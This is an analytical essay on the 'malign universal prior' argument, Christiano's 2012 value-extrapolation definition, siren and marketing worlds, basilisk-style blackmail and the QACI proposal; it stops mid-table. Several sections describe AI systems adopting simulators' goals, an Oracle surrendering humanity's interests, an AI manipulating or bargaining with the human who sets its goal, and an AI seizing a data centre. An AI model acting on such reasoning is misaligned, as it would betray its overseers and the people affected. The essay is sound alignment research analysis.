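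Even if the manipulators failed to coordinate, though, the prediction could still be manipulated. If they hold most of the weight and disagree, the forecast is a compromise between what they each want people to believe. Mikulik makes a similar point about data that agents have singled out as important. He is unsure which side would win, but thinks the natural explanation of the data would have almost no effect on the result.

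### The prediction of Alice's answer

Alice's log is an obvious target, since few decisions matter more than the choice of a powerful AI's goal. Xu describes a similar case in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. He thinks the function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe, though it might include a fraction of human values if the competing civilisations bargain with one another.

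Xu also notes that the universal prior is hard to compute and so may not matter in practice. This is less reassuring under Christiano's 2012 definition, where the AI only has to estimate what the shortest program would output. If the AI accepts the five steps, it can reason in general terms about which agents would likely want control of the log and what they would ask for, without simulating a foreign universe in detail.

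Suppose the AI then considers a question that Alice never received, such as whether it should hand over its data centre. The program returns whatever the agents choose to write. They have a detailed model of Alice, so the answer can match her vocabulary, punctuation and usual typing errors. The agents don't need to deceive the AI about the answer's source, because an AI that applies the definition correctly will take its goal from whoever wrote the shortest program's output.

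## Does the argument against the universal prior succeed?

Christiano's argument leaves three questions open. Do hypotheses containing manipulative agents have substantial weight? If they do, is that a mistake, or the right conclusion from the evidence? And would an AI that people could build, such as a trained neural network, have the same problem? Critics often accept one part of the argument and reject another. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, lists ten posts dating from 2018 to April 2025.

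### Can the agents understand a prior that nobody can compute?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that the agents would have to understand a computation better than the people who run it. Since no program can compute the universal prior, the agents inside one can't compute it either, and they can't simulate anyone who does. When Christiano and Xu describe agents searching other universes for users of the prior, they can only mean users of some computable substitute. But anyone who designs a substitute for practical use will favour programs that answer quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it answers is extremely slow. On this view, the agents can influence the universal prior but can't reason about it well enough to steer it, and they have almost no weight in the practical substitutes they can reason about.

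The agents also have a problem if the substitute includes their own program. Their simulation of its users then contains a copy of themselves, which runs slower than they do because their computer also has to simulate everything around the copy. By the time the copy reaches the moment when somebody reads its output channel, the agents are long past that moment and can't change what they wrote.

A commenter replied that different algorithms for one problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so understanding a computation often takes much less work than running it. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion takes about a billion steps, but someone who knows that the numbers from 1 to n sum to n(n + 1)/2 can find the answer on paper. The commenter's own example was a government that asks ten experts for advice. An expert who wants to sway the decision can guess which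 signals the officials trust and where the other nine experts are weak, without building a replica of the government.

This refutes the general claim that nothing inside a search can steer it, but it doesn't show that the universal prior has a shortcut like the formula. nostalgebraist answered that approximation might change the result completely. If the agents use an approximate prior, the agents inside that approximation may need a cruder one, and so on. Nobody has worked out what happens as this series continues. The commenter pointed out that chess programs play well even if they assume random moves deep in their search.

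Charlie Steiner had already described a more specific way around the problem in 2022. The agents need only the data that somebody is about to feed into the universal prior, not a prediction of its output. Until the first consultation, those data come from ordinary physics, so the agents can simulate the user's universe up to that point, copy the data and add the continuation they want. After the first consultation, the data may depend on an output that no program can compute. Steiner answers that the agents can simulate what would follow from each possible output, which adds one bit of program length for each bit of output. An honest program needs the same extra length, because it can't predict the output either.

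Steiner's reply is better than the general point about efficiency because it identifies the computation the agents have to do. It also fits Alice's case, since her colleagues finish the log before anyone applies the definition to it.

Some commenters tried to avoid the problem by giving the agents access to the prior through a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. One commenter worried that agents who depend on the oracle could only send random noise. Another replied that if the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the oracle's answers, the message still carries 99 bits. Neither commenter had a formal model of the situation.

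### Can they know where to write?

Michael Cohen, Christiano's opponent in the exchange about our descendants, accepts that agents could evolve in a simple program but denies that they could control what it prints. He imagines them on the work tape of a Turing machine, where the machine does its calculations. The machine prints its predictions on a separate output tape that it never reads, so the work tape contains no information about the output tape. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine prints a 0. Agents who build a beacon at a simple location therefore have no reason to think that the machine reads that location, or that it would print the bits they intend rather than the opposite ones. Cohen adds that agents who believe they exist because their machine predicts well would regard a false prediction as suicide.

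Christiano has a good answer to the symmetry between 0 and 1. Agents who want the next bit to be a 1 write out the whole record so far and then add a 1. A machine that swaps 0s and 1s when it reads their output contradicts the data already observed, so it loses all its weight. The machines that keep their weight read the record correctly, and they read the last bit correctly too. He also rejects the point about suicide, because the user only reasons about these programs and there is no running simulation to end.

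The agents still need some output rule to read what they write. Christiano thinks their signals would be easier to read than a camera. To illustrate, he supposes that one output rule in 2^1000 reads a particular camera, while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. Almost no rule reads either, but on these numbers the agents' programs would outweigh the camera's by a factor of 2^400.

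Cohen thought a program that selects the important data streams without the agents would need fewer bits than one that relies on them, and he guessed how many bits each would need. Each range is his 50% confidence interval for what his estimate would be after another hour's thought.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's guess (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not started printing | 18 | 10–30 |
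| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to reproduce important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a false prediction later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Sum for the agents | 96 | |
| The program without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, the program without agents has 2^66 times as much weight. Cohen later lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits. Christiano replied that the first three rows could be replaced by one program that scans many universes for a pattern that agents could deliberately create. He expected such a pattern to be easier to specify than "an important decision". Cohen tentatively put the difference at no more than about 8 to 15 bits.

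If the difference is that large, the agents' route takes 15 to 22 bits without the two decisions. Adding the 20 bits for those decisions leaves the agents 5 to 12 bits behind. But Christiano also argued that a program looking for deliberately created patterns could mostly skip the 15 bits for the first decision. If it skips them entirely, the agents are 3 to 10 bits ahead. These guesses are too rough to show which program is shorter.

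Steiner had expected the universal prior to be mostly harmless, because there seemed to be too few simple worlds to manipulate all the complicated ones. His estimates changed his mind, and he was about 85% confident in the new conclusion. He assumes that our universe takes a few hundred bits to describe and a simple computer no more than a few thousand. The longest part of an honest program is the code that picks out one observer from all the similar observers in every quantum branch, which could take 10^8 bits or more. The agents only have to pick out one user of the prior from all its users. If everyone consults the prior, this takes as many bits as the honest program needs, and the agents lose their advantage. If only one person in the universe ever consults it, they save almost all of those bits.

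Alice's log is much closer to the second case. Steiner specifically warns about the first person to use the prior for a decision that affects the rest of the universe.

A commenter objected that a universe with enough computing power for these simulations couldn't be simple. Steiner replied that a short program can run every possible program by giving each a few steps in turn, so a short description can lead to unlimited computation. But the commenter noted that this program becomes extremely slow, so the simplest places to write might come up before the agents had finished their simulations.

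### Is the belief in simulators a mistake?

If simulators really are the best explanation of the data, giving them a high weight isn't a defect in the prior, and an AI that acts on that justified belief isn't under attack. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, says that he used to be sceptical of the argument for this reason. He thought that the universal prior was a correct way to reason, so if it gave serious weight to the idea that somebody was simulating the AI and might interfere, people should take the idea seriously too.

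Conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that a computer inside the universe is doing the reasoning, so its data could come from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust. A hypothesis without simulators therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from the sensors of a thinking machine. A hypothesis with simulators can leave out most of these bits, because simulators who want to influence decisions would only imitate the data of decision-makers.

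People already know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it, so they don't need simulators to explain this. If it takes 40 bits to specify that the data belong to a thinking machine, the simulators gain a factor of about a trillion from a fact that shouldn't count in their favour. Wyeth compares reasoning from the universal prior to being surprised that you are a conscious being instead of a rock and inferring a conscious creator who takes a personal interest in you.

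This explains part of the anthropic update as an error, but perhaps not all of it. A reasoner that expected to be a thinking machine would still need bits to specify that it faces an important decision.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" He thinks the argument assumes a lot about the simulators and their universe. He also expects an AI to learn eventually that nobody is interfering. Simulators would interfere after pivotal moments. If these all have short descriptions, there can't be many, because fewer than 2^k descriptions are shorter than k bits. He concedes that the learning could take many years.

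He quotes Wei Dai, who had argued in response to an earlier post that the simulators needn't lose weight over time. They can stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from the real history, in which nobody has interfered. The AI in the new simulation would then see an uneventful record.

Several commenters on the post treated the problem as one of decision theory. One argued that simulators only run such simulations because they expect the AI to give in, so an AI that would refuse has little reason to think it is in one. Another objected that an AI needs a description of its situation before it can decide anything, which it gets from its prior. To the AI, a malign hypothesis is just a belief about the world. The AI might find that nearly every action seems to lead to disaster.

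The objection is right about an AI that forms its beliefs first and chooses afterwards. The first commenter was thinking of an AI that treats its own policy as evidence about whether simulators exist, but couldn't formalise the idea. That idea wouldn't help much with a goal that the AI takes from the shortest program, because such an AI can't refuse.

### The same result without the universal prior

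In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines a superintelligent Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and must either fight or give up territory. People ask the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of each choice ten years later.

By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win and the President would be pleased. But the Oracle thinks that other civilisations may have made millions of simulations of Oracles facing pivotal questions, which need little computation because each contains little besides the Oracle and its observations. There may be so many that it concludes it is probably in one. It decides that their likely purpose is to influence real Oracles that reason in the same way. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than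 human values, so the simulators would probably show it a satisfied President after a surrender and a dissatisfied one after a war. It therefore honestly predicts that surrender will be more popular.

In the story, the simulators can live in a universe like ours and feed observations directly to copies of the Oracle. This requires neither an output tape nor a short program that evolves life, so Cohen's objection doesn't apply. The Oracle also only makes reasonable guesses about what other civilisations do, rather than computing an uncomputable prior. The argument relies instead on counting simulated copies. Matolcsi treats the universal prior as one way to count them when the universe is infinite and there would otherwise be infinitely many copies on both sides.

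He blames the outcome mainly on asking for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose the Oracle assigns 99% probability to being in a simulation where its answer affects one unit of value, and 1% to being in a real situation where it affects a million. The real situation then contributes about 10,000 times as much expected value, so an adviser who weighed the stakes would answer as if the situation were real.

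This works only if the stakes are lower in simulations. Matolcsi acknowledges that simulators could offer large rewards in their own universe, though he thinks this makes little difference overall. Weighing the stakes is also harder for an AI that takes its goal from Alice, because it would first need to know what Alice values, and the hypotheses disagree about who Alice is. A participant in the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that malign hypotheses could dominate an AI's predictions about its own experiences without dominating its decisions, provided that the AI cares directly about the world. If it instead defines its goal by applying induction to its experiences, for instance to learn what a human wants, it becomes vulnerable again.

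The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, also denies that the problem comes from the universal prior's oddity. In her story, seven wizards summon a being with no memories to save their world, and it wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the local physics, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard or a milkmaid. It studies what kinds of civilisations exist in other universes, which Kosoy calls metacosmology, and finds that many of them would want to simulate a being in its position. The simulation hypothesis doesn't explain the wizards' world any better than ordinary physics does, but it explains why the being is in that position. The being decides that the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to serve them.

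Kosoy thinks the attack works only if the AI prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough to estimate what other civilisations want, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own inputs and outputs. She calls the last feature cartesianism. It requires each hypothesis to include a rule connecting the physical world to the AI's inputs, and simulators can make that rule shorter.

The argument also depends on who is reasoning. The milkmaid has little reason to think that anyone would simulate her. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer raises the same objection after the Oracle gives away his planet, and the Oracle replies that the farmer probably doesn't exist. An AI and its principal could therefore know the same facts about the world and still disagree about whether it is a simulation.

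One commenter told Kosoy that no argument from metacosmology would persuade him to stab his family, because he would always doubt whether he should be reasoning that way. She replied that he would doubt it because nobody knows much metacosmology yet, and asked him to imagine that it could explain the exact values of physical constants. Such an explanation would be a good reason to take metacosmology seriously, but nobody has produced one.

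If Kosoy is right, replacing the universal prior with one that penalises long running times may not help, because all three conditions could remain. She considers a preference for simplicity necessary for any powerful AI. Relying on limited reasoning power would be dangerous, since the protection could disappear as the AI improves. That leaves cartesianism as the condition to remove, and Wyeth also traces the problem to an AI that doesn't expect to be part of the world. But a participant in the discussion doubted that removing cartesianism would be enough, because the simulators would lose one advantage but keep the one they get from concentrating on important decisions.

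### Systems that can't run the programs

Steiner accepts that the universal prior is malign but says this doesn't matter for AI safety, because practical methods, such as training a neural network of fixed size, ignore hypotheses they can't simulate. He also doesn't think abstract reasoning would reintroduce the agents, because beings in a simple universe needn't have simple desires, and it would be hard to work out which bits they would write without running their program.

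Kosoy answers that an AI only needs a statistical picture of what simulators want. In Matolcsi's example, all simulators, whatever their values, would benefit if humanity handed power to an AI that estimates what likely simulators value and then serves them. An AI could infer this without simulating anyone, perhaps easily. This is a problem for Steiner's view if the AI reasons explicitly about other civilisations, but it gives no reason to expect the same behaviour from a network that doesn't.

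A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested limiting both the length and the running time of the programs that an AI considers. The AI would still have a guaranteed bound on its total prediction error, relative to the best program within those limits. Another commenter pointed out that the time limit would usually exclude our own universe too, so the remaining hypotheses wouldn't be literal descriptions of the world. The best of them might be a fast general-purpose predictor with goals of its own, and a bound on total error would still allow it a few well-timed false predictions. This danger doesn't depend on distant civilisations, and the commenters didn't establish how likely it is.

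The commenter who defended the argument from nostalgebraist's criticism said that an induction method that used its computing power perfectly wouldn't have this problem, because no program inside it could predict better than the alternatives. Real methods don't use their computing power perfectly. As a more ordinary example of a bad prior, the commenter described a planning program that learns to estimate how promising each position is. If the program learns to overvalue money as a means, it may consider only plans that make money, and act as if money were its goal even though its designers specified the right one.

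Mathematical results about the universal prior don't automatically apply to bounded systems. Neth argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff's method don't always converge as data accumulate, although the universal priors themselves do. A bounded system might therefore keep an initial bias indefinitely, but showing that the bias favours simulators would take a separate argument. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* describes malignity as a likely crux for the design of AI goals, and lists the universal prior, versions that penalise running time, and the implicit prior of neural networks as the usual sources of hypotheses. Of these, Christiano's argument directly covers only the universal prior.

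Even people who take the argument seriously doubt that it matters much for current AI. Wyeth isn't sure whether the question is purely academic, and Matolcsi thinks it probably won't matter in the real world in the intermediate term. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post wrote that an AI developed from a language model would be unlikely to reason so naively about where it is and could reject suspicious hypotheses as people do.

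None of this fixes Christiano's 2012 definition, which defines the goal itself in terms of the shortest program. If Steiner is right that the agents' choices are too hard to predict, an AI with that goal will be uncertain about what it should do, and it still won't have a reason to prefer Alice's answer to theirs.

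## Interference with an emulated human who is asked to decide

Even if the first step of Christiano's 2012 proposal works, something other than Alice could end up choosing the AI's goal. The first step works if the shortest program that fits the log is an emulation of Alice, which returns what she would have typed in response to any text. The second step puts this emulated Alice in a hypothetical environment with powerful computers, lets her reflect for as long as she likes, and gives the AI whatever goal she settles on.

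Christiano announced the proposal on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012). He wanted to delegate the decision because he thought that people working under the threat of catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and leave what philosophy they can to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". He didn't expect anyone to want an AI with the resulting values. He gave a precise definition so that people could state their objections to it clearly, and commenters on the post raised many.

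### A terminal with an unlimited computer

The definition combines a mathematical description of Alice's brain, called H, with an idealised computer, called T, with unlimited memory and time. Alice types a program, T returns its output, and the exchange continues until she gives her answer. Christiano said T could be a Turing machine with an input tape or a formal specification of Python running with unlimited memory. He expected Alice to start by making herself a very pleasant place to work. She might also create a community of colleagues from emulations of herself or other people, or from people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

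Christiano said Alice's process would probably output just a number, which the AI tries to control, rather than a list of values. The number can depend on the AI's behaviour because Alice can use T to simulate the AI and its surroundings before she answers. She might submit a number close to one if the simulated AI does something she approves of, and close to zero if it harms people. The real AI runs the same code as the simulated one, so it can raise the number by behaving as she would like. Christiano hoped this would let her control the AI in detail, for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

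### An answer nobody has to compute

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this kind of definition to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could find n by counting, but the prime number theorem gives a good estimate, since it implies that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 whole numbers around that size is prime.

The AI can treat Alice's verdict the same way. Christiano argued that an AI that can do any reasoning people can would know to avoid whatever people suspect the verdict would condemn, such as torturing humans. It could start with weak hardware and improve its estimate of the verdict later.

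One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* challenged this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file from which nobody can in practice recover the file. Suppose the designers give the AI only the hash of Alice's brain scan and tell it to search all possible scans for the one that matches. The definition still picks out Alice, and people know that she would object to torture, but the AI can't work out her objection from the definition. The reply was that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another and borrow their models, or ask them. The commenter doubted that an early AI could ask a useful question when nobody knows how to formalise "torture".

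The example shows that the AI needs some knowledge of people from outside the definition. Without it, the AI might try to compute the verdict instead of estimating it. Another commenter worried that it would then use up the universe to build the necessary computers.

The AI therefore acts on the deliberation it predicts. If it expects a program to deceive Alice in the 300th year of her reflection, it will start serving that program's goals today, even though neither that year of reflection nor the deception ever happens.

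### What Alice could do to herself

Several commenters doubted that one person could stay sane and keep her values for that long. One imagined kidnapping somebody, putting him in a box and telling him to spend the rest of his life on a moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that an unlimited computer would let Alice make her life pleasant. The commenter replied that it would also let her create an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and put off the question forever. Another said that she would have to organise a whole society of emulations while keeping her values and theirs from drifting, and considered this far too hard for one person.

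Christiano said that discovering he was in a hypothetical situation would change his view of how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Another participant pointed out a worse version of this problem. If people's real values are partly selfish, the emulated humans might eventually realise it and direct the AI to value them instead of the humans on Earth.

T will also run any program Alice types, including an AI more capable than she is. One participant concluded that the proposal assumes the emulated humans would learn to build a safe question-answering AI without accidentally creating a dangerous one first.

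Reconstructing her colleagues could be especially risky. If Alice ran short programs in order of length until one contained an Earth with the right people on it, she would be repeating the search that the first step used to find her. Some of the matching programs might contain simulators who have put altered copies of her colleagues where she is likely to look. Practical systems can't run programs that simulate whole universes, but T can. One commenter thought that no moral person would run such a search, because it would create worlds full of suffering along the way. If that is right, Alice would avoid the simulators without having thought about them.

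### Searching for a world that looks good

Christiano's proposal inspired Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), which describes how a search for a good future can go wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Armstrong starts with an evil AI that can only choose which future worlds to show human inspectors. It designs a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but conceals terrible suffering. The inspectors' values, standards and methods of detecting deception are much simpler than a universe, so the AI has plenty of room to satisfy them and hide the suffering. Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario and argues that the danger remains, because a siren world is possible whether or not anyone designs it, so a search through all possible worlds will eventually reach it.

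Truly good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds, because hiding misery takes extra machinery. Armstrong worries more about what he calls a marketing world, which scores extremely well with the inspectors because everything in it serves to impress them. It needn't hide anything evil. He imagines two superintelligences competing for a high score on a scale they both know. The one with puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything is better placed to win than the one with a population of independently happy people.

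How Alice picks a world from her search can matter more than how many worlds she searches. Suppose one world in a billion is good, one in 10^15 is a marketing world, and she searches 10^18 worlds. She will find about a billion good worlds and a thousand marketing worlds. If she takes the world with the highest score, she gets a marketing world. If she picks at random from the worlds that seem good enough, her chance of getting a marketing world is about one in a million. Armstrong recommends this second method, or a much smaller search. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future give only 2^25 (about 33.5 million) worlds. This is probably too few to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions puts in charge an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval.

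Christiano's proposal can break that condition. If Alice chooses her number by inspecting simulated worlds, the outer AI, whose goal she is defining, will look for whatever behaviour makes her submit the highest number. Searching cautiously doesn't protect her, because the AI is also searching and has no reason to stop at a world that is good enough.

A commenter found the danger too abstract, because nobody has the computing power to look at whole universes and so nobody could be seduced by one. That is fair for people on Earth, but Alice has the computing power. Armstrong added that people might face a similar problem if an AI simulated the consequences of its plan and asked them to approve it after a quick look.

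### Letting the AI in

A participant in the 2012 discussion worried about the number itself. If Alice reasons about the AI before answering, the AI's choices affect what she concludes. The AI might use this acausal control to make her write a definition that is easy to maximise. After further thought, the participant thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

Another commenter answered that the AI can't control a process that ignores it, so the process should take no input and output its result blindly. The commenter called this a reverse AI box problem. In the ordinary version, people try to stop an AI in a sealed computer from persuading them to let it out. Here, Alice is inside the sealed process and has to keep the AI out. Christiano replied that once Alice was powerful enough, she would of course let the AI in, "because this is how you control it".

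They were partly talking about different things. Suppose Alice finishes reflecting and defines the number as the average rating, by her criteria, of the worlds in which the AI might be acting. The AI should influence the value of that formula, since otherwise it would have nothing to aim at, but it should not influence Alice while she is still choosing the criteria. The commenter who proposed the sealed process drew this distinction. Another participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* suggested that Christiano saw the restriction on influencing Alice as a safety rule that she could relax once she understood enough theory. She might then partially simulate the AI to see how it would respond to different definitions.

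Removing the input doesn't by itself keep the AI out. T can run the AI's code without any connection to the outside world, and Alice can think about the AI without running it. The commenter who proposed the rule recognised this, but argued that Alice shouldn't run any dangerous AI in there, so the outer AI adds no new problem. This seems right about the precaution, but the outer AI would still be an especially bad program to run by mistake, because it is certain to have a stake in the number she submits.

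A sealed process also has the drawback that it can't take in new observations. One participant thought a self-contained map of the world or of human values was impossible, because observation has to be part of the solution. Alice knows nothing about Earth beyond the data that define her, so she can judge the AI's later actions only through simulations, which may be wrong.

### Bargains and threats

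Another commenter described the proposal as a trade between parties who never meet. The AI has power on Earth but cares only about the number it gets from Alice and her colleagues, who care about Earth but can't directly influence it. If all goes well, the AI builds a utopia and they reward it with a high number.

The AI can also hold out for better terms. Suppose Alice plans to submit a 1 for a wonderful Earth and a 0 for anything else, and the AI has a 60% chance of producing a wonderful Earth but a 100% chance of producing a mediocre Earth if it aims for that instead. Her terms give the AI an expected score of 0.6, while a promise to submit a 1 for a mediocre Earth would give it a score of 1. If she simulates the AI and finds that it does nothing under the strict terms, she may accept the looser terms.

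In 2013 the LessWrong user cousin_it announced a new argument, which he called X, against Christiano's approach, and reported that Christiano had agreed it was serious. He withheld the details because X was based on "basilisks", a subject then forbidden on the forum. Here, a basilisk is an argument that merely thinking about a possible agent can expose a person to its threats. He said there was only one obvious way to combine basilisks with Christiano's approach, and that readers who understood both could find it in about five minutes.

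He may have had a combination like this in mind. A distant agent wants to control the AI's goal. H and T define Alice mathematically, so an agent that knows the definition can predict what she will do. Alice has an unlimited computer and can simulate the agent in return. By working out the agent's policy, she learns, without receiving any message from it, that it will torture a million people unless she chooses the goal it wants. If she gives in, the real AI predicts this and adopts the agent's goal.

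Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he had no idea which problem cousin_it meant, but he agreed that blackmail can let a remote attacker take control of an AI whose designers haven't prepared for it. He thought this threatened any AI that ends up with a logical decision theory, whether or not its goal is indirect. He thought it also threatened an AI that considers only the physical effects of its choices, if that AI meets agents who can make credible commitments. A defence would need a stable situation in which nobody uses blackmail, and he said nobody yet knew how to describe one.

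Yudkowsky's view is more convincing than that of another commenter, who thought that basilisks, if they worked, would defeat every indirect approach but no direct ones. An AI with a directly specified goal can also model an agent that threatens something it values. But a successful threat could do more damage when the goal is indirect. An AI that already has its goal might give up something it values and still pursue that goal afterwards, whereas if Alice gives in, the threat determines what the AI's goal is.

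Vladimir Nesov, who favoured a version with a team of emulated researchers, was less worried. He doubted that anyone could clearly separate blackmail from ordinary bargaining, and thought one should avoid bargaining with strong opponents until one knew how to do it well. He argued that the researchers could notice any problem that people can notice now, and could refuse to bargain until they were ready. He found it more plausible that the designers would get the outer AI's decision theory wrong. The AI might then lose a bargaining game itself and effectively stop trying to find out what the researchers want.

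Nesov's answer shows that Alice can avoid the trap, but she may have to refuse threats almost every time. Suppose the agent loses one unit by carrying out a threat and gains a hundred if the threat succeeds. The threat is then worth making if she gives in more than about 1% of the time, and if success would give the agent control of a powerful AI, a much smaller chance could be enough. Alice can also decline to simulate the agent, but this works only if she recognises the danger before she has worked out what the agent would do.

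His concern about the outer AI also limits how much the designers can leave to Alice. The outer AI needs some way of making decisions before it has a good estimate of anyone's conclusions, and a threat could reach it during that time.

*acausal normalcy* offers some hope that distant agents might develop norms against such behaviour. Civilisations could influence what others tolerate by refusing certain kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes. Such norms would help Alice if the agents she models follow them, but a single agent that doesn't could still threaten her.

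### The same question for people on Earth

The choice of an AI's goal could go wrong even without a simulator or a hypothetical human. If real people spent a century making that choice with the help of very powerful computers, their values could drift, they could run a dangerous program, and they could fall for a marketing world. If they judged the AI by its plans, it would have a reason to make plans that impress them.

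Threats require another agent, but that agent only has to predict the people making the decision, not simulate their surroundings. Of the dangers to Alice's deliberation, only the altered colleagues depend on the kind of simulators that the malign prior argument describes. In 2012 Christiano also considered whether the outer AI might believe it was in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives. He expected a properly formulated updateless decision theory, one of the logical decision theories, to avoid this. The problem concerns the AI's own situation, however, and would arise even if nothing interfered with Alice.

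Others can watch the people on Earth and intervene, a protection Alice lacks. If the group becomes obsessed with a siren world in its thirtieth year, somebody can switch off the computers and ask what happened. Alice's colleagues can test her environment on a small scale beforehand, as one commenter suggested. But once they have written down H and T, her whole deliberation follows from the definition, and no one can intervene partway through.

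## QACI, which asks what a person would have answered

Christiano's 2012 definition needs a program that behaves like Alice, and the shortest such program may belong to an outside simulator. Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI, pronounced "quashy"), tells the AI to find a particular file on Alice's computer and work out what she would have written if the file had contained something else. QACI doesn't model Alice separately, because she, her desk and her colleagues are all part of the universe in which the AI finds the file.

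Orthogonal, a European non-profit that does alignment research, announced QACI as its main agenda when it launched. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) divides the work into writing a goal entirely in mathematics and designing an AI that pursues any such goal it is given. carado considers QACI the best candidate for the first part, but it does not cover the second.

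Data may be easier to define than people or objects. When a reader asked whether QACI could first solve a simpler problem, such as making an AI maximise diamonds, a defender of Orthogonal's approach replied that diamonds are harder. A definition of "diamond" has to stay correct whatever the AI later learns about physics, whereas a sufficiently unusual string of bits is the same string under any physics. This is a good reason for the AI to look for a file first, but it still has to find the right copy.

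### One week with a different file

Somebody generates a long random string and saves it in a file on Alice's computer, and she reads it immediately. The file actually contains noise, so she has nothing to answer. If it contained a readable question instead, she would have a fixed period to save an answer in a second file. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake puts this period at about a week. The AI's goal depends on the answer Alice would have saved, although she never actually writes it.

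The first question is fixed in advance, for example "return a good scoring of actions", so the AI can't choose a question that manipulates her. It can't put pressure on her in person either, because the week comes before its launch. Leake took this idea partly from PreDCA, a proposal in which the AI looks for the agents that built it.

A week is short for settling the goal of a powerful AI, so Alice can ask another question by giving a mathematical expression as her answer. The next question goes into the same file in the same week, and a fresh Alice reads it along with her predecessor's notes. A thousand years of reflection would take about 52,000 of these weeks. No single Alice spends centuries in isolation, which removes much of the worry that an emulated human would lose her sanity. But a bad idea can still pass from one Alice to the next through the notes.

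The chain also needs backups. If each week had a 0.1% chance of going wrong, for instance because a truck hits Alice, a single chain of 52,000 weeks would almost certainly fail. Leake's solution is to assign several weeks to the same question, so that in later weeks Alice can ignore a missing or incoherent answer. Alice can also ask for the result of a calculation too large for any real computer and receive it in the next question. This gives her much the same power as the unlimited computer in Christiano's proposal, with the same risk of running a dangerous program.

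### From universes to a score

Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* starts with a prior over universes. Each hypothesis gives a universe's initial state and the rules by which it develops. In their sketch, the universes run on a universal quantum Turing machine, which can carry out any quantum computation.

Within a universe, step *n* gets a weight proportional to 1/*n*², so later moments count for less. Leake rejects halving the weight at every step because late moments would then have almost none. After 1,000 steps, halving leaves a weight of 2^−1000, while the square rule leaves about a millionth.

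The square rule also affects simulators. Under the universal prior, a program can specify tick 2^300 in very few bits, but here that tick has a weight of about 2^−600. The rule penalizes Alice's universe for its age too, so it helps only if a simulator's copy of the file appears after more steps than hers. Each doubling of the number of steps adds a penalty of two bits.

The next part uses a pair of programs to locate the file. One splits the state of the universe into the file's contents and everything else, and the other puts the two back together. In a universe that ran on the Game of Life, the first program might read the file from a particular set of cells. Short, fast programs get more weight. The locating rule can also use shared information, such as how a laptop stores memory. This information counts only once, even if several searches use it.

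The second program replaces the question by combining a new text of the same length with the unchanged remainder. The first program must then be able to read the new text back. A replacement gets more weight if the altered universe shares more of its past with the original.

Finally, the definition searches the altered universe's future for Alice's answer. She marks the answer with a signature, a long code that should be very unlikely to occur elsewhere. The definition then evaluates her text as mathematics and discards anything that doesn't give a score to each possible action.

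Leake and Persson add two large blocks of data, which they call observations, to identify Alice's world. Her colleagues produce one before the question and the other between the question and the AI's launch. The blocks might contain an explanation of QACI, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model.

A simplified reconstruction of the main formula, based on Leake and Persson's verbal definitions and not in their notation, is

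score(a) = Σₕ P(u) × P(x) × L₁ × L_q × L₂ × Σₛ Rₕ(s) × s(a)

- *a* is an action the AI could take.
- *h* is a hypothesis, made up of an initial state *u*, the shared information *x*, and a location for the question and for each observation. The sum Σₕ covers every hypothesis in which the question comes before the second observation.
- P(*u*) is the prior weight of the initial state, and P(*x*) is the weight of the shared information, which is higher if it is simpler.
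- L₁, L_q and L₂ are the weights of the locations of the first observation, the question and the second observation.
- *s* is a scoring function that Alice might return, and *s*(*a*) is the number between 0 and 1 that it gives to the action. The sum Σₛ covers all such functions.
- Rₕ(*s*) is the share of the answers found under *h* that evaluate to *s*. These shares add up to one.

The AI looks for the action with the highest score. It returns that action, which could be a single computer command, and then stops. Leake expects the command to build and start a better AI.

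The shares in Rₕ add up to one so that a hypothesis doesn't lose weight when Alice's answer is hard to find. But this could magnify a mistake. If Alice never replies under some hypothesis, and the search finds only a one-in-a-billion match elsewhere, that match counts as the whole answer.

### Two places where the file might be

A separate note, *QACI*, describes the search result as a weighted list of possible locations, such as 40% for one and 25% for another. Suppose the first is Alice's laptop and the second is a replica of it on an outside simulator's computer. The AI can either give people a textbook on AI safety or seize a data centre. If we ignore all other locations, the scores might be as follows.

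| Location of the question | Weight | Score for the textbook | Score for seizing the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
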